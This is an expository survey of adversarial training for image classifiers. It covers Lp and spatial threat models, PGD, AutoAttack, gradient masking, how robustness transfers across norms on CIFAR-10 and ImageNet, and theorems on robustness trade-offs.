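# Generalization of Adversarial Training to Unseen Threat Models

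## Threat models, adversarial training and what counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input to cause as large an error as it can within limits the trainer set beforehand, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. The model may still fail on changes outside those limits. For example, an image classifier that withstands faint noise on every pixel may fail when someone tilts the picture, bends it slightly or shifts its colours. Since at least 2017, researchers have studied how far resistance to one kind of change carries over to others, mostly with image classifiers.

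### Perturbation sets

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network does this by computing a score, called a logit, for each label and returning the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an altered version of x that a person would still label the same way but that the classifier gets wrong.

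Nobody has a formula for whether a person would still label an altered image the same way, so researchers instead define the set of altered versions of an image x that the attacker may use. This set is called the threat model, or perturbation set. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual form, in which the set contains every valid image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε for a chosen distance d and budget ε. An image z in this set is adversarial if the classifier gives its top score to a wrong class. The distance determines the threat model's type and the budget determines its size, so changing either one makes a new threat model.

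The most common distances are the Lp norms of the change δ = z − x. L∞ is the largest change to any single number, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The set of all δ within budget is called a ball, even for L∞, where its shape is a cube.

At the usual budgets, neither the L∞ ball nor the L2 ball contains the other. Most results in this field use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. Each image is 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A typical L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. An attacker who changes every number by that amount produces a change of L2 length 1.74, well outside the usual L2 budgets of 0.5 or 1. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can instead change a single number by half its range, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget permits.

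Lp balls also leave out a great deal that people would call a small change. Shift an image by one pixel and it looks the same, but almost every number in it changes. Four other perturbation types recur in the literature:

- Rotation and translation. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker choose three numbers, an angle of up to 30° and two shifts of up to about 10% of the image size.
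- Warping, or StAdv, from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. Each pixel of the new image fetches its colour from a slightly displaced spot in the old one, and a penalty keeps neighbouring pixels moving together.
- Recolouring, or ReColorAdv, from Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. A single function maps every colour in the image to a new colour, so all pixels of one shade change alike. Limits on the function stop any colour from moving far and make similar colours move similarly.
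- JPEG-space attacks. The attacker converts small patches of the image into the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, perturbs those within an L∞ limit, and converts back.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem, and later work has mostly kept their form:

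$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, (x, y) for an image and its true label drawn from the data distribution D, S for the allowed changes, and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer alternates between attacking the current batch of images and updating the weights by gradient descent on the attacked images, as if they were the training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so the justification for the procedure is empirical, based on the steady fall in adversarial loss during training.

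If the loss came close to zero, no perturbation in S could cause the network to make an error. The objective does not constrain the network outside S, so any robustness there is a by-product.

### One step of projected gradient descent

No one can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss: it takes a small step that raises the loss, returns to the allowed set if the step has left it, and repeats. For an L∞ budget the update is

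$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, on the scale from 0 to 255. Take a pixel whose red value was 120 and which earlier steps have pushed to 127. If the gradient there is positive, the step moves it to 129. That is nine levels from the original and the budget is eight, so the projection pulls it back to 128. Suppose another pixel started at 60, now stands at 57, and has a negative gradient. It moves to 55, which is within budget, and stays there. All 3,072 numbers move like this at once.

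The update uses only the sign of the gradient because, under an L∞ limit, moving every number by the full step counts as no larger a change than moving just one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) gives the general rule that each update moves in the direction that raises the loss most for a given length in the chosen norm, then goes to the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance. Under L2, the step follows the gradient itself and the projection shrinks the whole change, so if δ has length 1.25 and the limit is 1, the projection multiplies δ by 0.8. Under L1, the steepest step changes only one number, so progress is slow.

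The 2017 CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unmodified images.

### Measures of accuracy

Those two figures for the adversarially trained network are its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attacker may alter every image within a stated threat model, and it is hard to interpret without knowing that threat model and the attacker's budget.

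With several attacks there is a choice of how to combine the results. Suppose a model faces ten images and two attacks, say L∞ noise and a warp:

| Images | Under L∞ noise | Under the warp | Correct under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | correct | wrong | no |
| 4, 5, 6 | correct | correct | yes |
| 7, 8, 9 | wrong | correct | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | no |

The model classifies six out of ten images correctly under each attack, so both robust accuracies and their average are 60%. Only images 4, 5 and 6 are classified correctly under both attacks, so the union accuracy is 30%. Two attacks with 60% robust accuracy each could give a union accuracy anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many of the same images they break.

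Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define an average error and a union error. The union error counts an image as an error if any one attack breaks it, so it is never lower than the average error. They regard the average as the clearer view of trade-offs between perturbation types and the union as the right measure for security, because a real attacker will use whatever works. The two can differ widely. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ noise and measured 49.0% accuracy under L∞, 19.2% under L2, 4.8% under StAdv and 54.5% under ReColorAdv. The average accuracy across the four attacks was 31.9%, while the union accuracy was 1.0%.

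The same paper introduces unseen mean accuracy, the average accuracy over only the threat models left out of training. For this network, those are L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv, and its accuracies on them average 26.2%. The paper's table gives 19.6%, which is their sum divided by four instead of three. The other CIFAR-10 rows for networks trained on one of the four attacks contain the same error, so the printed column understates their unseen accuracy relative to methods that trained on none of the four.

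### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Running attacks gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because a poor search can miss the worst point in the perturbation set and make a model look more robust than it is. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) separates this worst point, the ideal attack, from the attack procedure that searches for it.

The best-known way for this to happen is gradient masking: adversarial examples exist, but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was among the two that did not rely on it. They also list five warning signs:

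- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, which only query the model, beat white-box attacks, which have full access to it.
- An unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing all five checks doesn't rule out gradient obfuscation.

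Rounding can cause gradient masking. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer stores it as zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence where this happened for almost every coordinate, so PGD had almost no gradient to use. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

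The risk of overestimating robustness is greater than usual for unseen attacks, because training against one norm can mask gradients for another. Tramèr and Boneh saw this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their network, trained on gradient-based L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, seemed to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. High accuracy on an attack left out of training may therefore reflect the attack's failure to find adversarial examples rather than real robustness.

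AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to reduce such errors, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The other two are FAB, which is also white-box, and Square Attack, which is black-box. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Of more than 50 published models, all but two had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

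Most results outside the Lp balls come from evaluations less thorough than AutoAttack. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for the L∞ and L2 figures, but only a single procedure each for StAdv and ReColorAdv. Rotations need a different kind of search. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps get stuck on them, and instead tried all 775 combinations of angle and shift on a grid.

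### Two meanings of "unseen"

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "unforeseen attack" in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* for an attack that the defence's designer did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. Their benchmark reserves six attacks for testing and scores a model on each with UAR, which compares it with models trained on that attack. Many of their experiments use ImageNet-100, every tenth class of the 1,000-class ImageNet photograph collection, because adversarial training on the full set takes so much computation. Laidlaw and colleagues use "unseen" similarly, for any threat model absent from training. Neither usage requires the new attack to be stronger than the one used in training or to overlap with it.

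Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask for more. Call the threat model used in training the source and the attacker's threat model the target. If the target lies inside the source, the adversary is foreseen, and low loss on the source guarantees low loss on the target. The adversary is unforeseen only if the target strictly contains the source, so that the attacker can do everything the trainer prepared for and something else besides. The loss on the target is then at least as large as the loss on the source, and the difference between them measures what the mismatch costs. (They go on to bound that difference by how far the network's features can move within the target set, a quantity they call variation.)

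The strict and loose senses classify some attacks differently. Raising an L∞ budget from 8/255 to 12/255 makes an adversary unforeseen in the strict sense, even though a designer who trained on L∞ noise already knew about that type of attack. Recolouring is unseen in the loose sense for a network trained on L∞ noise, but it is unseen in the strict sense only if the attacker may also use L∞ noise. Networks trained on LPIPS, a distance used as a proxy for human judgement of similarity, are a third case. Their training did not include L2 noise, but Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS set already contains a large part of the other threat models in the usual tests, so such results are closer to the foreseen case than to the unforeseen one.

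This difference affects published numbers. Laidlaw and colleagues (2020) and Dai and colleagues (2022) both trained CIFAR-10 networks on L∞ noise with a budget of 8/255 and then tested them on recolouring. They report accuracies of 54.5% and 47.47% respectively, but the two figures are not comparable because the attacker had different options in each test. The 54.5% is accuracy under recolouring alone, and it is higher than the same network's 49.0% under L∞ noise. The 47.47% is accuracy when the attacker may use either recolouring or L∞ noise, so it cannot exceed the second network's accuracy under L∞ noise alone. That accuracy was also 47.47%, which means recolouring broke no image that the noise had not already broken. The second network's accuracy under recolouring alone can't be determined from these figures, and it could be higher than 54.5%.

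For StAdv, the two papers report 4.8% and 4.38%. The definition hardly matters here because the warp alone causes nearly every image to be misclassified. The two ways of counting give noticeably different results when the new attack is weaker than the one used in training.

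## How robustness transfers between Lp norms

A classifier that is robust within one Lp ball is also robust within a smaller ball of every other Lp norm, but for images this guaranteed ball is tiny. Trained networks usually exceed the guarantee, by amounts that vary widely. On CIFAR-10, robustness from training against L∞ noise transfers well to L2 attacks but hardly at all to L1 attacks.

### What one ball guarantees about another

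The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The corners of the L∞ cube lie well outside the L2 ball and even further outside the L1 ball, since their L1 norm is 8/255 × 3072 ≈ 96. But along any single axis, an L∞ attacker can move only 8/255, or about 0.031, while L2 and L1 attackers can move much further.

The largest L2 ball that fits inside the cube touches the middle of each face, so the guaranteed L2 radius is only 0.031. The guaranteed L1 radius is the same. When transferring robustness from L2 to L∞, the limit comes from changes that spread over every coordinate. Changing each of d coordinates by r gives an L2 length of r√d. With d = 3072, an L2 ball of radius 0.5 therefore contains an L∞ ball of radius 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. The same calculations give the rest of the table, where the percentages compare each guaranteed radius with the usual budget.

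| Robust within | Guaranteed L∞ radius | Guaranteed L2 radius | Guaranteed L1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 (6%) | 0.031 (0.3%) |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 (29%) | 0.5 | 0.5 (4%) |
| L1, 12 | 1.0/255 (12%) | 0.22 (43%) | 12 |

The overlap looks even smaller when measured by volume. In two dimensions, a circle and a square of equal area can share about nine-tenths of that area. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that for L2 and L∞ balls of equal volume, the shared fraction goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, and it is already close to zero at the size of ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, the L2 ball with the same volume as the usual L∞ ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of about 0.84. A random point in the L∞ ball has an L2 norm of about 1.0, so it lies outside the L2 ball. A random point in the L2 ball usually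 has a coordinate near 14/255, so it lies outside the L∞ ball. But attackers don't choose points at random, so the shared volume is a poor predictor of how well a trained network will hold up.

### Robustness to L1 and L∞ together

Robustness to two norms can guarantee more than robustness to either alone. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, considered a classifier whose prediction is constant within both an L1 ball of radius ε₁ and an L∞ ball of radius ε∞, and asked what this implies for the norms in between. A perturbation outside both balls must have some coordinate larger than ε∞ and absolute values that sum to more than ε₁. The L2 norm of such a perturbation is smallest when one coordinate is at ε∞ and the rest of ε₁ is spread evenly over the others. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, this minimum is 0.218, barely above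 the 0.217 that the L1 ball guarantees alone.

For an affine classifier the guarantee is much larger. Such a classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. A flat boundary that misses both balls also misses every point on a line between them. The classifier is therefore safe throughout their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein showed that the shortest change that leaves the hull has Lp length

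$$r_p = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. This covers every p between 1 and infinity. For CIFAR-10, ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5. For L2, q is also 2, so the radius is 12/√382.25 ≈ 0.614, which is above the usual budget of 0.5.

A shorter argument gives nearly the same number. Let m be the gap between the right class's score and a wrong one's, and let w be the weights that determine how the gap changes with the input. The smallest change that closes the gap has L1 length m/max|wᵢ|, L∞ length m/Σ|wᵢ| and L2 length m/√(Σwᵢ²). Since Σwᵢ² is at most max|wᵢ| × Σ|wᵢ|, the L2 length is at least the geometric mean of the other two. Here the geometric mean is √(12 × 8/255), again about 0.614.

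Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, divide the space of images into regions and act as an affine classifier inside each one. The hull argument therefore applies as long as the hull stays inside one region. To make the regions large enough, Croce and Hein trained small networks with a penalty that pushes the region borders and class boundaries away from the training images. These were the first networks with useful provable robustness to perturbations in every Lp norm with p ≥ 1.

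For larger networks the formula is only a rule of thumb, but it did well in one direct test. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) took an L∞-trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and briefly retrained copies of it on L1 and L∞ attacks. They chose pairs of budgets with the same hull radius (printed as 0.6178, slightly above what the formula gives), while the radius guaranteed by the union of the two balls ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. If the union determined L2 robustness, the copies should have differed a lot. Their L2 robustness curves were similar, as the hull predicts, even though none of this retraining used L2 attacks.

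The result doesn't run in reverse. Training on L2 alone leaves a network without the L1 and L∞ guarantees that the argument starts from.

### Transfer measured on CIFAR-10

In the same 2021 paper, Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, each against a single norm, and attacked all of them with strong adaptive versions of PGD. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

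| Trained on | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

L1 training comes within four points of L2 training's accuracy on L2 attacks, and L∞ training comes within nine. The L∞-trained network loses almost all its accuracy under L1 attacks.

The containment table predicts much of this. In five of the six ways to train on one norm and test on another, a larger guaranteed radius goes with a larger share of a specialist network's accuracy. The exception is training on L∞ and testing on L2, where containment guarantees only 6% of the L2 radius but the network keeps 87% of the specialist's accuracy. A likely reason is that the guarantee must cover attacks that change only one coordinate, which are rarely the strongest L2 attacks. An L2 perturbation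 of size 0.5 spread evenly changes each coordinate by only 2.3/255, well within the L∞ radius used in training.

An L1 budget of 12 spread evenly would change each coordinate by only 1/255, so an L1 attacker has more reason to concentrate its changes in fewer coordinates. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much this matters by running L1 attacks with an added cap on the change to any one coordinate. The cap made little difference against ordinary networks. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under some cap of 32/255 or less, and in two of them it did so under a cap of 2/255.

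On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the L1 version of AutoAttack's PGD lost more than 5% of its successes against L∞-trained vision transformers when the change to each input value was capped at 64/255, the loosest cap tested. The geometry suggests this result, since L∞ training defends against small changes to every value but not large changes to a few. The evidence is mixed, however, because a second L1 attack, SLIDE, kept 95% of its successes with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and just 4/255 on ImageNet. SLIDE's results are harder to interpret because its capped and uncapped versions also differed in how they returned to the allowed set.

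### An early L1 attack on an L∞-trained network

Researchers found the L1 weakness within months of the first strong results for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had released an MNIST network trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and invited others to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit and used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which looks for a misclassified image while penalising a weighted sum of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm of the change. They ran EAD on three undefended networks together, then tested the resulting images on the defended one.

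At a middle setting of the attack's strength, these images fooled the defended network 94.5% of the time. The successful changes had an average L1 length of 34 and an average L2 length of 4.2. Both are much smaller than the largest changes allowed in training, at the corners of the training cube, which have an L1 length of 235 and an L2 length of 8.4. But the attack changed a few pixels by a large amount, with an average largest change of 0.97, more than three times the L∞ limit. PGD could also fool the network almost every time with a budget of 0.8, but its changes then had an average L1 length of 270, compared with 58 for EAD at a similar success rate.

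Whether a change of 0.97 to a pixel is "small" is debatable. Sharma and Chen judged visibility by looking at examples, and at the mildest setting they tested, EAD succeeded only 39.9% of the time. They also tried training with a larger L∞ budget, but at 0.4 training failed, with 11.35% accuracy even on clean images. Ones make up exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the network was probably labeling every image "1". An L∞ budget large enough to allow these L1 changes also allows changes that erase the digit.

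L2 attacks also lower the accuracy of L∞-trained MNIST networks. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites an earlier test in which accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks and to 0% under L0 attacks, which limit only how many pixels change.

### Transfer across perturbation types and budgets

These tests used one or a few budgets per norm. Kang, Sun and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), before building their benchmark of unforeseen attacks. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 at full 224 × 224 resolution, each against one type of attack at one maximum budget, and tested every network against 32 attacks. This gave a grid of accuracies, with training attacks as rows and test attacks as columns.

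The 32 attacks came from five types, with budgets that doubled at each step:

| Type | Smallest budget | Largest budget | Number of budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 32 | 6 |
| L2 | 150 | 4,800 | 6 |
| L1 | 9,562.5 | 612,000 | 7 |
| JPEG | 0.03125 | 1 | 6 |
| Elastic warp | 0.25 | 16 | 7 |

The Lp budgets are on a scale from 0 to 255. The elastic attack warps the image like StAdv, but keeps neighbouring pixels together with a blur instead of a penalty. Every attack was targeted at a randomly chosen wrong class. During training, the budget varied randomly between zero and the maximum. Kang and colleagues used more attack steps in testing than in training (50 instead of 10, and 100 instead of 30 for elastic warps), but they weren't confident that even this solved the elastic attack's search problem.

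L2 training looked like the better default. Kang and colleagues compared L2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 with L∞ budgets from 1 to 16. L2 training was slightly worse on L∞ attacks and better on all the other types. Against the stronger half of the attacks, training at the largest L2 budget matched or beat L∞ training even when they picked the best L∞ budget for each attack. (Their later benchmark compares the two again.)

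How well L2 training transfers to L∞ depends partly on the size of the L2 budget, and the large budgets used here help explain why L2 training lost so little on L∞. Each image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388, so an L2 ball of radius 300 contains an L∞ ball of radius 0.77. Each L2 budget therefore covered about 77% of the L∞ radius it was paired with. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the L2 budget covers only 29%, and L2 training loses 21 points of L∞ accuracy.

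Elastic warps gave the opposite result. Networks trained on them did better against warps than against any other attack. Training with elastic budgets of 4 or more generally raised accuracy on large warps and lowered it on every other type of attack. A comparison at one small elastic budget would have missed this effect. More robustness to one type of attack can therefore mean less robustness to another, and theorems show that this trade-off is unavoidable in some settings.

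Kang and colleagues also showed how easily a bad choice of budgets can create or hide transfer. They deliberately cut down their own grid, removing the small budgets for L1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the large ones for L∞ and L2. In the smaller grid, L1 seemed to be a stronger attack than L∞, L2 or JPEG, and training on the other types seemed to give almost no protection against warps. Neither was true of the full grid, where training on other types did protect against weak warps. They suggest two rules for choosing a range:

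- At the smallest budget, an adversarially trained network should be about as accurate as an ordinary network is on clean images.
- At the largest budget, the attack should cause a substantial loss of accuracy even after training against it, or change the images enough to confuse people.

Even with a good range, a budget of 4 for one attack has no natural equivalent for another. They therefore drew only conclusions that would still hold if the budgets were rescaled.

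### Cross-norm transfer in current models

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured 30 published robust networks under L0, L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, using 1,000 images for each. Instead of fixing a budget, their attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, which gives robust accuracy at every budget at once. Some of their CIFAR-10 results at the usual budgets:

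| Network | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained, from a 2019 library | 51.5 | 58.6 | 4.7 |
| L∞-trained, among the strongest tested | 67.8 | 70.3 | 10.4 |
| L∞-trained ResNet-18 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 4.4 |
| L2-trained ResNet-18 from the same paper | 44.0 | 77.1 | 43.6 |
| L1-trained | 35.7 | 62.2 | 51.7 |

As L∞ training has improved, L2 robustness has improved too. The strong L∞-trained network in the second row does as well on L2 attacks as an L2-trained network from the 2019 library, which scored 70.4%. L1 robustness has barely improved. Of the twelve CIFAR-10 networks with L∞ training, eleven scored between 4.4% and 15.4% under L1. The twelfth was trained with a method that relies on rejecting suspicious inputs, and it scored zero on all three norms without that option. The tradeoff is clearest between the two ResNet-18 networks, where the L2-trained one has 13 points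 less L∞ accuracy and 39 points more L1 accuracy than the other.

For those eleven networks, accuracy drops by an average of 51 points from L∞ to L1. *Auto-ART* (2026) also finds that L∞-trained models are weakest against L1 attacks, but reports an average drop of only 23.5 points from L∞ to worst-case accuracy across ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Such averages depend heavily on the choice of models and perturbation budgets.

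Robustness rankings depend on the perturbation budget even within one norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. At the usual L2 budget, the strong L∞-trained network in the table beats one trained on L1, L2 and L∞ together by 11 points, but the jointly trained network does better at larger budgets.

On ImageNet, the choice of budgets can change which norm a model looks least robust to. For an L∞-trained ResNet-50 from the 2019 library, Croce and Hein measured 17.7% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 2 and 0.0% under L1 attacks with a budget of 255. For an L∞-trained network from the same library, Scionis and colleagues measured 3.4% under L2 with a budget of 3 and 6.7% under L1 with a budget of 40. Neither pair of numbers alone is enough to conclude that L∞ training transfers better to one norm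 than to the other.

Networks with the same training norm and nearly the same L∞ accuracy can differ widely under other norms, so budgets don't fully explain how robustness transfers. Two of the L∞-trained ImageNet networks in the 2026 study scored 45.3% and 46.1% under L∞, but 4.8% and 25.6% under L2, and 8.1% and 36.1% under L1. Architecture may be part of the reason. Croce and Hein compared an L∞-trained ResNet-50 with a transformer, DeiT-S, from the same research group. The two networks had L∞ accuracies of 36.7% and 35.6%, but under L2 the ResNet scored 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%.

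Transformers aren't always the better choice. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks against L∞ noise of 4/255 on six datasets, then tested them on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, common corruptions and clean images. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, ahead of attention-based ones. The study concerns small training sets. Its overall comparison also includes clean images and L∞, the norm used in training, so a network could come out ahead without transferring robustness especially well between norms.

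## Why robustness to one perturbation type can cost robustness to another

A network trained against one perturbation type may do badly on another simply because its training didn't include the second type. But training on the large elastic warps in the last section lowered accuracy on every other type of attack, which suggests that training against one type can also reduce robustness to others. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this tradeoff is unavoidable for one simple task, where no classifier can resist both small L∞ changes and small L1 changes, regardless of how it is trained.

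### A task where L∞ and L1 robustness conflict

The task, adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

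If d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η = 0.02. One weak feature is almost useless on its own, since its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But for y = +1, the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 away from the label. This moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, and its sign is then right only 2.3% of the time. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the sum by at most 2, which barely matters. For x₀ the reverse holds. A change of 0.04 can't turn 1 into −1, but an L1 budget of 2 is just enough to do so. With p₀ = 95%, the two obvious classifiers have these accuracies:

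| Classifier | Clean | L∞, 0.04 | L1, 2 | Average error under the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 50.1% |

One might hope to do better by combining the two kinds of feature. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules this out. For an L∞ budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2. The proof takes five steps:

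1. Take the inputs with label +1. The L∞ attacker subtracts 2η from every weak feature, so their mean falls from η to −η. The strong feature is still +1 with probability p₀.
2. Take the inputs with label −1. Their weak features already have mean −η. The L1 attacker flips the sign of x₀, at a cost of 2, so it is now +1 with probability p₀.
3. The two groups now have exactly the same distribution. If a classifier answers +1 on a share q of the first group, it also answers +1 on a share q of the second. It is right on q of the first group and 1 − q of the second.
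4. The same argument works for label −1 under the L∞ attack and label +1 under the L1 attack.
5. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 1, and the average error is exactly 1/2. Better attacks within the same budgets can only raise it.

A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of 1/2. Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive when no model can achieve an average error below 1/2. The union error is at least as large as the average error, so it can't fall below 1/2 for such types either.

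The result depends on the L∞ budget being large enough to carry the weak features all the way to the other class. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh consider an L∞ budget of 1.5η, which is 0.03 here, with an L1 budget of 3 and p₀ = 97.7%. The classifier

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0) + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i\Big)$$

is then right under both attacks on at least 65% of inputs. It uses only the sign of x₀, which limits how much an L1 attacker can gain by changing that feature. Cutting the L∞ budget by a quarter was enough to make some joint robustness possible.

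### L∞ noise against rotations and shifts

Theorem 2 replaces the L1 attacker with one who rotates or shifts the input. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid, like pixels, and let x₀ vary around y with a standard deviation of 1/α. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them does not change it. The only effect of a rotation or shift is therefore to move x₀ to another position. Let N be the number of positions it can reach. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

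Each attack is easy to resist alone. With d and α as before, a classifier that uses the sign of x₀ has 2.7% error under L∞ noise of 0.04, and one that ignores the 49 positions and sums the other features has 2.3% error under shifts. But any single classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N).

The proof has the same structure as before, except that this attacker can't change the value of x₀ and has to disguise it in two moves:

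- The attacker swaps x₀ with the feature at a random one of the N positions. The weak features have a standard deviation of 1, so a value near +1 or −1 doesn't stand out among them.
- The attacker then looks among the N values for one that could pass as the strong feature of an input with the opposite label, and puts it where x₀ used to be.

The result looks like an input whose strong feature points to the wrong label and whose weak features point to the right one, which is also what the L1 attacker produced. The 1/√N comes from a slight imperfection in this resemblance. The best test for a hidden x₀ adds up N terms, one for each position. Hiding x₀ changes only one term, while the sum's random variation grows like √N, so the change is about 1/√N of the noise.

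For α = 2, N = 49 and d of at least 200, Tramèr and Boneh estimated numerically that no classifier can get its average error below about 42.5%, although separate classifiers can keep the error under each attack below 10%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the weak features are interchangeable. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related, and a rotation moves all of them, so the theorem is at best a loose model of the spatial trade-offs that Engstrom and colleagues saw in some trained networks.

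### Dual norms in linear classifiers

The same conflict appears in linear classifiers, which classify an input x by the sign of a score w·x + b. As in the last section, resistance to L∞ changes depends on Σ|wᵢ|, and resistance to L1 changes depends on max|wᵢ|. L1 and L∞ are called dual norms because how much an attack measured in one can change the score depends on the size of the weights measured in the other, and L2 is its own dual.

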